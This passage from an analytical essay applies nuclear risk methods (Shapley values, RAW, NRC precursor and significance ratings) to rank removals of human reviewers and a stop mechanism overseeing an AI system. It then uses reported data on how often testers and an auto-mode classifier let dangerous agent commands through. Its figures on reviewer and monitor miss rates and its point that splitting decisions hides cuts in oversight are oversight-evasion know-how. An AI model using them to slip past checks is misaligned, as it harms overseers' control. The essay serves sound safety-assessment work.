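Only the Shapley value divides the actual rise among the removals without a remainder. The individual and total effects are easier to explain, however, and together they reveal more about the system. C's individual effect of 0.989 and total effect of 0 show that switching it off would have been disastrous on its own but made no difference given the other two removals. C's Shapley value of 0.629 could also describe a safeguard whose removal always added 0.629 to the risk, regardless of which others had been removed.

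### Orders that never happened

The company removed its safeguards in the order A, B, C, but the Shapley value gives equal weight to all six possible orders. C's value of 0.629 comes from the two orders in which C goes first (0.330) and the two in which it goes second (0.300). The order that the company followed, in which C goes last, contributes nothing to C's value.

Epidemiologists have faced the same objection. Mason and Tu cite Rowe and colleagues, who found it unrealistic to imagine eliminating one risk factor while the others stay as they are. Mason and Tu prefer to enter the risk factors in a single order that follows the causal sequence. Smoking in pregnancy can lead to low birthweight, which can lead to intellectual disability, so they enter smoking first.

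Every test of causation compares what happened with something that did not, so using imaginary cases is not a fault in itself. But the Shapley value reorders the whole sequence of decisions, whereas the but-for test changes one decision and keeps the rest of the history fixed. Reordering is harder to defend if some of the resulting sequences were impossible.

One reply is to average only over the possible orders. Suppose a contract obliged the company to keep C for as long as anyone was reviewing actions. Only the orders A, B, C and B, A, C would remain, and the average would be 0.495 for each reviewer and 0 for C. This restriction reverses the ranking, so an investigator would need good evidence that the contract ruled out the other four orders.

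Another reply is to weight each order of removal by its probability. Marichal and Mathonet prove that Barlow-Proschan importance takes this form in general, even when the items' lifetimes depend on one another. If the managers were ten times less likely in any month to switch off C than to drop either review, the probability that C's removal disables the system would fall from 0.667 to 0.134, and each reviewer's would rise to 0.433. Applying the same weights to the added risk gives 0.432 for each reviewer and 0.125 for C.

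Weighting makes most sense before any removal, when nobody knows the order. Afterwards, the actual order has a probability of 1, so each removal's weighted average is its increment in that order. An investigator who still averages over all orders must therefore argue that the dates should not count. That might be true if the managers decided separately and the timing was accidental.

### Baselines and bundled decisions

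A Shapley value divides the difference between two states, so it depends on the starting state the analyst chooses. If the investigation covers only the period after A's review ended, the risk rises from 0.1009 to 1. B and C then get 0.450 each, compared with 0.180 for B and 0.629 for C when the investigation began earlier. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides the risk of an extreme event among the actions of several interacting agents, measures from a safe baseline. A company may have no obvious safe baseline, since its original safeguards may already have been inadequate.

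Like the Shapley value, RAW depends on a baseline, which in its case is the present risk. Any statement about how much a removal added to the risk implies a baseline. The investigator can state the baseline, give a reason for it and repeat the calculation with another.

The shares also depend on how the company bundles its decisions. If it drops both reviews in one decision, there are only two removals to put in order, and whichever comes first adds the whole 0.989. The reviews together then get 0.495, and so does C. When the reviews were dropped in two separate decisions, their combined share was only 0.360. Splitting a decision into smaller ones can therefore reduce its total share, and someone could use this to make a large cut in oversight look minor.

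An analyst can keep the group's share fixed by using only the orders in which A and B are adjacent. C then gets 0.495 and each reviewer 0.247, so the reviewers' shares add up to the share of the bundled decision. Someone still has to decide which removals belong together. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) cautions that its Shapley-based measure compares participants only within one model, and the same caution applies to comparing one company's percentages with another's.

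### The number of calculations

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the risk for every combination of safeguards present or absent, which means 2^n combinations for n removals. Borgonovo and Smith also grouped the events in their lunar model into 15 systems and calculated all 32,768 combinations in about an hour on a personal computer. At that speed, 20 removals would take about 32 hours and 30 would take almost four years. The individual and total effects require only 2n + 2 calculations, or 42 for 20 removals.

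Estimating the averages from a random sample of orders makes the calculation feasible. Ferguson and colleagues recommend drawing at least 1,000 orders. For 20 removals, 1,000 orders take about 19,000 calculations, or 35 minutes at the speed of the lunar model. The shares still add up to the whole rise, because they do so in every order drawn. In the invented system, 1,000 random orders would give C's share with a standard error of about 0.014, which is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between C's share and either reviewer's.

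Interchangeable safeguards reduce the work further. Four equally good reviewers and one stop mechanism have 32 possible combinations, but the risk depends only on how many reviewers remain and whether the stop mechanism is present, so the analyst has to calculate only ten risk values.

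## How nuclear regulators judge accumulated changes and overlapping failures

Operators change a nuclear power station many times over the decades it runs, and inspectors sometimes find that several safety systems had faults at once. The NRC therefore has to judge each planned change in light of earlier ones, and each past event in light of everything else that was wrong at the time. An AI company that loses its safeguards one by one poses the same two problems.

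### Limits on a planned change

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how a plant's operator can use PRA to support a request to change the terms of its licence. Operators may use another method if they can justify it. Revision 3, which the NRC issued in January 2018, appears to be the latest.

The main measure of risk is core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year of a reactor's operation. What happens to a request depends on how much the change would raise this frequency:

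| Increase per reactor year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | Does not normally consider it |

A total core damage frequency of 10^-4 per year means a reactor would suffer core damage about once in ten thousand years of operation. A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before measures to protect people nearby take effect. A change has to satisfy both sets. If a plant's total core damage frequency already seems to be well above 10^-4, the NRC wants the operator to focus on lowering it, even when the proposed increase is tiny.

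These limits apply to the size of the increase, so they avoid a weakness of fixed RAW thresholds, which let a riskier plant add more risk. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and keeps some discretion near them. It considered letting operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection, but chose to permit only small increases in risk because the calculations are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

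The rules may change. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261, on evaluating plant changes. The guide's draft, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), applied only to certain reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. The agency has also held public meetings on a broader proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

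### Measuring each change against the present system

Suppose the company adopts a similar rule that no single change may add more than 0.1 (an invented limit) to the probability that a harmful action goes ahead. A manager proposes dropping A's review, which adds 0.090, and the company approves. A year later, another manager proposes dropping B's review. If the analyst uses the original fault tree, in which A still reviews actions, this change also adds 0.090 and passes.

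| Removal | Added risk, original system | Added risk, present system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B, after A | 0.090 | 0.899 |
| Sum | 0.180 | 0.989 |

Together, the two removals add 0.989, and every harmful action now goes ahead. The analyst's arithmetic was correct, but the tree still used A's failure probability from before A was removed. With that probability set to 1, the same calculation would have given 0.899 for B, nine times the limit.

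To prevent this, the NRC expects the operator's model to represent the current plant, including the effects of earlier licence changes. Because models can lag behind, the NRC also asks the operator, in section C.6.3.2 of the guide, to list the changes it has submitted for approval that the model does not yet include. For each change, the operator gives the calculated change in risk, the equipment and procedures affected, any qualitative arguments, any commitments it made to offset the change, and the results of monitoring since. It may also list earlier changes that lowered the risk. This is partly to show that the operator does not use PRA only to justify one increase in risk after another.

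In the company's case, a list of the affected safeguards would be more useful than a separate risk figure for each change. An analyst who saw that both changes removed a reviewer would know to calculate their combined risk. The NRC acknowledges that such combined effects are sometimes hard to model.

The list omits some changes because the guide covers only those that need the NRC's approval. A separate regulation lets operators make others on their own, and these enter the calculation only if the operator keeps the risk model up to date. The invented company has no regulator, so it makes all its changes without outside approval.

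An operator can also combine several changes in one request. If any of them increases risk, the NRC wants to know the effect of each change as well as their combined effect, so the operator cannot hide a bad change behind good ones. The NRC also rejects some trades, such as accepting more risk from fairly likely initiating events in return for less risk from earthquakes.

### Many small steps

Updating the baseline does not prevent a slow decline. Suppose the company keeps both reviews but increases the workload in eighteen steps, each of which raises each reviewer's failure probability by 0.05. Measured against the updated baseline, the first step adds 0.012 to the risk and the last adds 0.097. Every step therefore stays below the limit of 0.1, but at the end neither reviewer catches anything and the risk is 1.

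A limit on the total risk would prevent this. If the company also refused any change that took the risk above 0.2, it would have to stop after the sixth step, because the seventh would raise the risk from 0.161 to 0.203. At the sixth step, each reviewer would miss four actions in ten.

The NRC's condition that a plant's total stay below 10^-4 serves the same purpose, but it applies only to increases of at least 10^-6. For smaller increases, the operator does not have to calculate the total. A plant that started at 10^-5 could in principle undergo ninety changes of just under 10^-6 each before it approached 10^-4. Tracking should reveal such a trend, and when a request comes close to the limits, the NRC asks for the cumulative effect of previous changes. But the guide sets no separate limit on that cumulative effect, so someone still has to decide when the trend has gone far enough.

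### Defence in depth alongside the numbers

A change can make the system more fragile without changing the calculated risk. Suppose the company drops A's review and trains B until B misses one harmful action in a hundred. B alone now misses as many actions as A and B together did before, so the risk stays at 0.01099. But the minimal cut set {A,B} has become {B}, so B's failure is now enough for the harm to occur. If B is ill one day and nobody fills in, every harmful action goes ahead, whereas in the old system A would still have reviewed them.

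The NRC looks for such weaknesses with a separate test of defence in depth. The operator has to consider whether the change would preserve:

- a reasonable balance among the layers of defence, from preventing disturbances to protecting the public after a release
- capable equipment, without too much reliance on procedures to make up for its weaknesses
- redundancy, independence and diversity
- defences against common-cause failures
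- several barriers between the radioactive material and the environment
- defences against human error
- the intent of the plant's design criteria.

Replacing two reviewers with one better reviewer reduces redundancy and would conflict with the NRC's rule that a combined request should not create significant new cut sets.

The test for common-cause failures can reveal problems that the calculation does not. If the company moves both reviewers to the same log, an analyst who still treats their misses as independent will calculate no change in risk. But if the log causes a fifth of each reviewer's misses, the true risk is 0.0272. The NRC accepts that PRA gives some insight into common-cause failures, but it also wants the operator to consider, without relying on the numbers, whether the change introduces a new shared cause or weakens a defence against one.

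The second item on the list is awkward to apply to human oversight. For nuclear plants, the NRC prefers engineered systems to procedures and manual actions, and an operator who wants to rely more on people has to justify it. Reviewers A and B are people following a procedure, so by this standard the company would need a strong case for switching off the stop mechanism, C, and relying on more careful reviews instead.

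The main argument for a separate test is that PRA contains only the failures someone thought to include. The NRC regards defence in depth as protection against the failures left out. It also admits that analysts cannot yet explicitly assess how organisational performance affects a plant's risk. That is a serious gap when the hazard is an organisation that gradually cuts back its own oversight.

A test of redundancy would also reveal the problem at the first removal, while the company still has both reviewers. Dropping A's review passes both the limit on each change and the limit on the total, and updating the baseline does not help because nothing has changed yet. However, the result of the redundancy test depends on judgement. The NRC asks whether a change would "significantly" reduce redundancy or a layer of defence but does not define the word numerically, so two competent analysts could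 disagree about dropping A's review.

After making a change, the operator has to monitor whether the equipment performs as the analysis assumed. At this stage, the NRC worries most that changes to a large class of equipment could together cause more failures than predicted. It expects operators to introduce a change gradually when its effects are uncertain. The company could likewise drop A's review for a small part of the AI system's work first and measure how many harmful actions B then misses.

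### How close an event came to core damage

Since 1979, the NRC has analysed past events through its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program, which began shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event or fault that could have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. A committee that reviewed the first PRA of a commercial nuclear plant had recommended such analyses in 1978 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

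The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two measures. When an initiating event has occurred, such as a loss of outside power, analysts use conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that core damage would follow, given that event and the failures that accompanied it. The probabilities in the invented system are also conditional, because they assume that the AI system has attempted a harmful action. The measure rates a near miss by how likely it was to end badly, so an attempt made while A was absent would score 0.1009 even if B caught it.

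If equipment was faulty but no initiating event occurred, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability over the exposure period, which is the time during which the equipment could not do its job. For small probabilities:

increase = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × exposure period

This increase is also called an importance, according to the programme's description. It equals the difference form of RAW multiplied by the time the fault lasted.

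The exposure period can begin long before anyone notices the fault. Suppose an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. The exposure period is then a month, even if the repair takes a day.

If a reactor shut down automatically while equipment was faulty, analysts may need to calculate both measures, and they report the higher one. A fault counts as a precursor if it increases the probability of core damage by at least 10^-6. The threshold is sometimes higher for initiating events, which excludes routine shutdowns. At 10^-3 or more, the NRC calls the event a significant precursor and includes it in reports to Congress.

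### Faults that overlap in time

In a windowed event, the exposure periods of two or more faults overlap. In one NRC example, two pumps from different cooling systems are each inoperable for three months, and these periods overlap by a month and a half. Analysts evaluate the overlap separately from the periods when only one pump is inoperable.

As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose the plant's core damage frequency is normally 10^-5 per year, doubles if either pump is out, and rises to 10^-3 if both are.

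| Period | Length | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|---|
| First pump out | 1.5 months | 0.00000125 |
| Both pumps out | 1.5 months | 0.00012375 |
| Second pump out | 1.5 months | 0.00000125 |
| Total | 4.5 months | 0.00012625 |

An analyst who considered each pump separately, assuming the other was working, would get 0.0000025 for each and 0.000005 in total. The correct total is about 25 times as high, and 98% of it comes from the overlap.

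Analysts can only include overlaps they find. They search a plant's other event reports, going back a year at most. If a report of an overlapping fault arrives after they finish an analysis, they do not redo it, although they look for overlaps again if they later analyse the second fault. Operators do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a redundant system, because the rest can still do the job. These are the failures whose importance depends most on what else is broken. The NRC says inspection reports and discussions with its regional analysts partly make up for this.

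Planned maintenance creates the opposite risk, that an outage is counted twice. The NRC's plant models already include an average probability that a part is out for maintenance, so an analyst who enters an actual outage has to make sure the model does not also count that average.

### Rating one deficiency at a time

The NRC also has a Significance Determination Process, which rates individual performance deficiencies, meaning failings by the plant's operator. Each one gets a colour according to how much it increased the probability of core damage:

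| Colour | Increase in core damage probability |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Red | 10^-4 or more |

With some exceptions, the rating leaves out equipment that was unavailable for an unrelated reason. In the example of the two pumps, if each had failed because of a separate deficiency, each deficiency would be rated White, at 0.0000025, but the whole episode, at 0.00012625, would be in the Red range.

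The process also gives no rating if the operator did nothing wrong. The precursor programme includes every fault that analysts find, whether or not anyone was to blame. In February 1996, the reactor Catawba 2 lost its outside power while an emergency diesel generator was out for maintenance. The programme put the event at 2×10^-3, which made it a significant precursor.

The two often agree when a single deficiency explains an event. Since 2006, the programme has used the colour rating from the Significance Determination Process in such cases instead of repeating the analysis, provided the reactor did not shut down automatically and the rating covers every fault present at the time.

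Separate ratings help a regulator who must respond to each failing, because the rating of one failing does not depend on what else was broken. But someone who reads only the separate ratings may not notice that two moderate failings were dangerous together. If the company's removals were rated separately, the ratings would show each removal's individual effect but omit the interaction between A and B.

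### Davis-Besse, 2002

The NRC applied both methods to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), an inspection in February 2002 found three leaking nozzles in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. One had begun to crack around its circumference, and another came loose during repairs. The vessel head was also damaged.

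The analysis covered two other problems. Debris could have clogged the emergency sump, which collects water after a leak so that pumps can send it back to the core. The high-pressure injection pumps might also have failed while recirculating that water. These faults made one another worse because the damaged vessel head made a serious leak more likely, and the plant might then have needed the sump and the pumps.

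With all of these conditions in one model, the increase in core damage probability was 6×10^-3, or six in a thousand. The NRC rated the deficiencies separately under the Significance Determination Process:

| Deficiency | Colour | Range for that colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nozzle cracks and damage to the vessel head | Red | 10^-4 or more |
| Emergency sump | Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Design of the injection pumps | White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

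The Red rating is in the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003), and the White one is in its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2004). The NRC (2003) had linked a preliminary Yellow rating to the sump problems. In its later letter on the final Yellow rating, the NRC mentioned that people had questioned how it evaluated several faults at once, and said it had determined the rating independently of the damage to the vessel head.

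The combined figure is sixty times the lower boundary for Red, but the colours are too coarse to show whether most of the risk came from the overlap. The Yellow and White ratings together account for at most 1.1×10^-4, less than 2% of the combined figure. The rest could come from the vessel head alone, since Red has no upper limit, or from combinations of the head with the sump and the pumps. The two programmes may also have made different assumptions.

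### What the figures depend on

These calculations need a model of the plant. The programme started with only two sets of event trees, one for each type of reactor in US commercial use. An event tree is a diagram of what can follow an initiating event. As Sattison describes, analysts later divided the plants into classes, and from 1994 they had 75 plant-specific models to cover more than 100 reactors. A model has to be specific enough to be informative about a given plant, but if it is too specific, there is too little operating data to support its probabilities.

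The models are still incomplete. The NRC added earthquakes to all of them by the end of 2017 and high winds by 2020, but most do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts estimate those risks from other studies, often only qualitatively.

Failure data came from the industry's own history. For the first precursor report, analysts went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They estimated how often safety functions failed by dividing the number of observed failures by the number of times plants had tested or needed those functions. They could do this because many similar plants had been running for years.

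The law requires operators to report certain failures and departures from their licence terms. The NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant who would readily notice a missing report, and the penalties can be severe. Sattison considers compliance almost complete. Even so, analysts did not recognise until the late 1990s that having a key component out of service for a long time could matter even when the plant had enough backups. They then changed their search to find such cases.

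A second analyst and a manager then review every potential precursor that passes the initial screening. If the analysis confirms a precursor, more senior managers also review it, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on the assumptions. The NRC publishes the detailed analyses, including those of complex events that fell below the threshold.

A similar programme in another industry would need a good model and, according to Sattison, a recognised authority to run it, consistent reporting rules, and ways to overcome the secrecy and fear of repercussions that keep people from disclosing failures. He also warned in 2004 that the nuclear programme's methods had changed too much over the years for anyone to work out long-term risk trends from its reports.

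### What the programme ranks

The programme ranks events and plant conditions by seriousness. It gave the same score, 6×10^-3, to the condition of Davis-Besse in 2002 and that of Shearon Harris in 1991, where high-pressure injection had been unavailable for a whole refuelling cycle. A 1985 event at Davis-Besse scored higher, at 10^-2. In that event, the main supply of water to the steam generators failed, an operator's error cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve did not close properly.

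The figure of 6×10^-3 is for the plant's overall condition in 2002. The programme does not divide it among the vessel head, the sump and the pumps, or among the people responsible for them. The colours cannot be used as shares either, because each is a separate rating that covers a range of values. Dividing the figure into shares would require a further calculation, such as the Shapley value.

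## Ranking removals in an AI system's deployment history

To rank the oversight removals at an AI company, an investigator must start from the company's records, calculate the total added risk, and then divide it among the removals. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is establishing which safeguards were missing at which times and how effective they had been.

### The procedure

1. Fix the top event and the period under investigation.
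2. List each removal with its date, its scope, how long it lasted and what replaced it.
3. Match each removal to the safeguard functions it took away.
4. Estimate a range for the failure probability of every safeguard and every replacement.
5. Split the period at each date when a safeguard left or returned, and recalculate the risk for each part.
6. Multiply the added risk in each part by the number of harmful attempts expected in it, and add up the results.
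7. Calculate the effect of groups of removals as well as single ones, and divide the total among the removals.
8. Repeat the calculation across the ranges from step 4, and report the highest and lowest rank that each removal reaches.

Scope matters because absences can overlap in the actions they affect as well as in time. Suppose the company keeps both reviewers but lets each skip half of the AI system's actions. If A and B skip the same half, nobody reviews those actions, and the risk per attempt rises by 0.495. If they skip opposite halves, one reviewer still sees every action, and the risk rises by only 0.090. A note that "reviews were halved" fits both cases, so the investigator needs the rule that determined which actions each reviewer skipped.

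Step 3 is needed because one decision can remove several functions. If the company closed the channel reviewers use to raise an alarm, A and B would still read every action and the staffing records would not change, but the effect on the risk would be the same as removing both reviewers.

Steps 5 and 6 amount to one formula:

added expected harm = sum over all parts of (risk in that part − original risk) × attempts expected in that part

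This is close to the NRC's calculation for faulty equipment, with harmful attempts in place of initiating events.

### Two absences that overlap

Suppose the AI system in the invented example attempts one harmful action a year on average, and an attempt is equally likely in every month. The company drops A's review on 1 March and restores it on 1 September. It drops B's review on 1 July and restores it on 1 October. A is absent for six months and B for three, and both are absent for two months, July and August. The stop mechanism, C, stays in place all year.

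| Months | Absent | Added risk per attempt | Expected attempts | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to June | A | 0.0899 | 4/12 | 0.0300 |
| July and August | A and B | 0.9890 | 2/12 | 0.1648 |
| September | B | 0.0899 | 1/12 | 0.0075 |
| Total | | | 7/12 | 0.2023 |

The company would expect 0.011 harmful events if both reviewers were present all year. Their absences add 0.202, and 81% of that comes from July and August.

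An investigator who assessed each absence separately, assuming the other reviewer was at work, would get 0.045 for A and 0.022 for B. The sum, 0.067, is a third of the correct figure, for the same reason that separate ratings understate windowed events at a nuclear plant. It would have been correct if the absences had not overlapped, so the same nine months of absence would have done a third of the damage if the company had waited for A to return before dropping B's review.

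Ranking the two removals takes one more step, and the methods from earlier sections do not all agree:

| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added if this were the only absence | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Harm avoided by keeping this reviewer | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Shapley value | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Harm added in order of date | 0.045 | 0.157 |

A ranks first in the first three rows, by the same margin apart from rounding. With only two removals, these three methods always give the same margin, because they differ only in how much of the interaction they assign to each reviewer, and each method assigns both reviewers the same amount. B ranks first in the last row because counting by date assigns the whole overlap to the reviewer who left second.

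A ranks higher because its absence lasted twice as long. Per month of absence, B's Shapley value is higher (0.030 against 0.019), because A was already absent for two of B's three months. A manager deciding which absence to shorten first would look at the overlap rather than at either total.

The list of removals also leaves out the company's decision on 1 July not to restore A before removing B. Restoring A would have prevented 0.150 of the added harm, more than three times what A's absence would have added if B had stayed in place. Companies rarely keep a dated or signed record of a failure to restore a safeguard, so an investigator has to look for such failures at each point where the configuration changed.

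### Whether the ranking holds

The calculation so far assumes that each reviewer misses one harmful action in ten. Changing those figures moves the Shapley values a good deal:

| A misses | B misses | Total added harm | A's share | B's share | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.202 | 0.112 | 0.090 | A |
| 30% | 10% | 0.207 | 0.087 | 0.120 | B |
| 10% | 30% | 0.257 | 0.187 | 0.070 | A |
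| 30% | 30% | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.093 | A |

The total is more stable than the ranking. It stays between 0.20 and 0.26, while A's highest share is more than twice its lowest.

If the reviewers are equally good, A ranks first whatever their error rate, because A was away for longer. The ranking reverses only if A was clearly the worse reviewer. If B misses 10% of harmful actions, for example, it reverses when A misses about 18%. An investigator who knows only that each reviewer misses between 5% and 20% therefore has to report that either removal could rank first. Evidence comparing the two reviewers would settle the ranking sooner than a more precise estimate of how good reviewers are in general.

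Other assumptions matter less here. If a misleading log causes a fifth of each reviewer's misses, as in the earlier common-cause failure example, the total falls to 0.192 and A still ranks first. The number of harmful attempts does not affect the ranking as long as it is constant, since doubling it doubles every figure. If the AI system became busier during the year, later absences would count for more, but B would overtake A only if attempts were more than four times as frequent from July onwards.

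### What AI-specific risk assessment provides

Wisakanto and colleagues provide a full procedure for applying PRA to AI and a spreadsheet, which was still an alpha version when they described it. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the AI system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access, tools and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they write scenarios that lead to harm, split them into steps and estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which the spreadsheet converts into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects.

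The result ranks scenarios and aspects of the AI system, but not safeguards. Assessors record existing safeguards as background information. The three outputs are a report card, a table that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the assessors' reasoning. None of them shows how much the risk would change if one safeguard were missing.

One technique in the framework, bottleneck analysis, resembles an importance measure. Assessors hold every aspect fixed except one and ask what harm would become possible if that one reached its highest plausible level. An analyst could do the same for safeguards by repeating the whole assessment without one of them. The framework also has a matrix for recording how pairs of aspects interact.

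However, the likelihood levels would be too coarse for the invented system. The top level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10. Before any removal, about one in 91 attempted harmful actions goes ahead, which is below that level. Removing A's review raises this to about one in ten, just inside the top level. Then also removing B's review means every attempt goes ahead, which is still in the top level. An assessor would therefore record a change after the first removal but not after the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk.

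The way teams settle disagreements creates a similar difficulty. After discussing their reasons, assessors adopt the highest of the remaining estimates to avoid understating the risk. That is sensible when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, but in a ranking it could put one safeguard above another only because the assessors disagreed more about it. The framework's documentation rules are more useful for ranking because they require assessors to record their evidence, their assumptions and how far the estimates would shift if a critical assumption changed. Step 8 of the procedure needs this information.

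*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) is closer to the calculation in this section. Its central quantity is the probability of harm given that the AI system has failed and a certain share of the work is automated. The paper compares this to the failure probability of a barrier in reliability engineering. This probability describes a whole configuration, so ranking the safeguards still requires a way to divide the differences between configurations among the safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses fault trees and event trees and assigns a probability to each step.

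Much other work avoids probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including gradual loss of control, without quantifying them. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) borrows strategies from the nuclear industry, but only ones that need no probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which models a system as a hierarchy of controllers and looks for unsafe control actions. One requirement it derives is that safeguards must always match what the deployed AI system can do. A safeguard can stop meeting that requirement without anyone removing it, if the AI system becomes more capable.

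This caution is reasonable because an importance measure requires a scenario structure and parameter values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as primarily qualitative and points out that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters.

No one appears to have published a calculation of Birnbaum importance, FV, RAW or RRW for the deployment history of a real AI system. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) has the closest title, but it uses neural networks to calculate FV quickly for large fault trees and does not analyze an AI system.

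### How often people let agents act without approval

Step 4 requires failure probabilities. In 2026, some relevant data became available for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Most of it comes from Anthropic and concerns its own agent, Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code asked the user's permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval.

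Users let AI agents run with full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

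In fault-tree terms, these users dropped one safeguard and partly replaced it with another, interrupting the agent. It is hard to estimate how much protection the replacement gives. An interruption comes after the agent has started, which is too late if the action can't be undone. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rising rate of interruptions therefore doesn't establish that users catch more harmful actions.

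Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications and could not see any later review by customers, so the true level of oversight could be higher. An involved human may still miss problems, so an analyst also needs to know how often this safeguard works, which the 73% does not measure.

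### How often reviewers miss dangerous commands

On that second question, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

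Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. The high approval rate alone would be weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless actions. Together, the two rates suggest that users pay more attention when a decision is larger and less frequent.

Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053. Anthropic also states that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The remaining entries follow by subtraction:

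| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These counts are enough to calculate importance measures for two real safeguards, at least under test conditions. If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, 110 commands would have got through. Without the tester, 116 would have got through, so the tester's RAW is 116 / 110 = 1.05. Without the classifier, 910 would have got through, so the classifier's RAW is 910 / 110 = 8.3.

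The counts can also be used to check whether testers and the classifier missed commands independently. If they had, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The classifier let through 12% of the commands that testers approved but only 4% of those that testers refused, so the two tended somewhat to miss the same commands. The effect is small here, and an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the overlap by about a tenth.

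There are several reasons not to use these error rates directly in a risk model. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones might be harder for both to catch. Anthropic also sells the product, benefits when users let it run for longer, and published the results to explain a decision it had already made. Still, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the bias would have to be enormous for their true rate to match that of reviewers A and B.

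The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. The miss rate depends on the kind of threat. In a separate trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The same safeguard therefore has several failure probabilities, and an investigator has to define the top event before choosing one.

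### The worked case with measured error rates

If A and B had been as inattentive as the average tester, each would have missed 86.4% of harmful actions. The same two absences would then have added 0.091 expected harmful events instead of 0.202. Assessing them separately gives 0.088. The overlap hardly matters because two such reviewers provide little backup for each other. A still ranks first, but the expected harm with both reviewers present all year is 0.747 rather than 0.011.

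If reviewers A and B are equally good, the added harm rises as they get worse until each misses about 36% of harmful actions, and then falls because less protection is left to lose. An investigator can therefore attribute less harm to removing very poor reviewers than to removing good ones. A company could use this in its defence and would be right in a narrow sense. Its larger failure, however, would be having relied on reviewers who caught so little, and a ranking of removals does not include that.

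The decline within a session is large enough to reverse the ranking. If A usually worked at the end of long sessions and missed 95% of harmful actions, while B worked at the start and missed 83%, B's removal would rank first even though B was away for half as long as A. An investigator using average error rates would miss this, and would need to know how many prompts each reviewer had already handled.

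A replacement can matter more than any of these corrections. Suppose again that each reviewer misses one action in ten, and that during A's absence the company used an automated check that misses 11%. If the check's misses are independent of B's, A's absence adds almost no risk while B is at work. In July and August, the automated check is the only reviewer left, and the added risk per attempt is 0.100 instead of 0.989. The total for the year falls from 0.202 to 0.024. An investigator who recorded that A's review had ended but overlooked the automated check would overstate the added harm about eightfold.

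### Changes that developers have documented

Developers publish some changes to their own oversight, and three from 2026 illustrate how much of the procedure such records can support.

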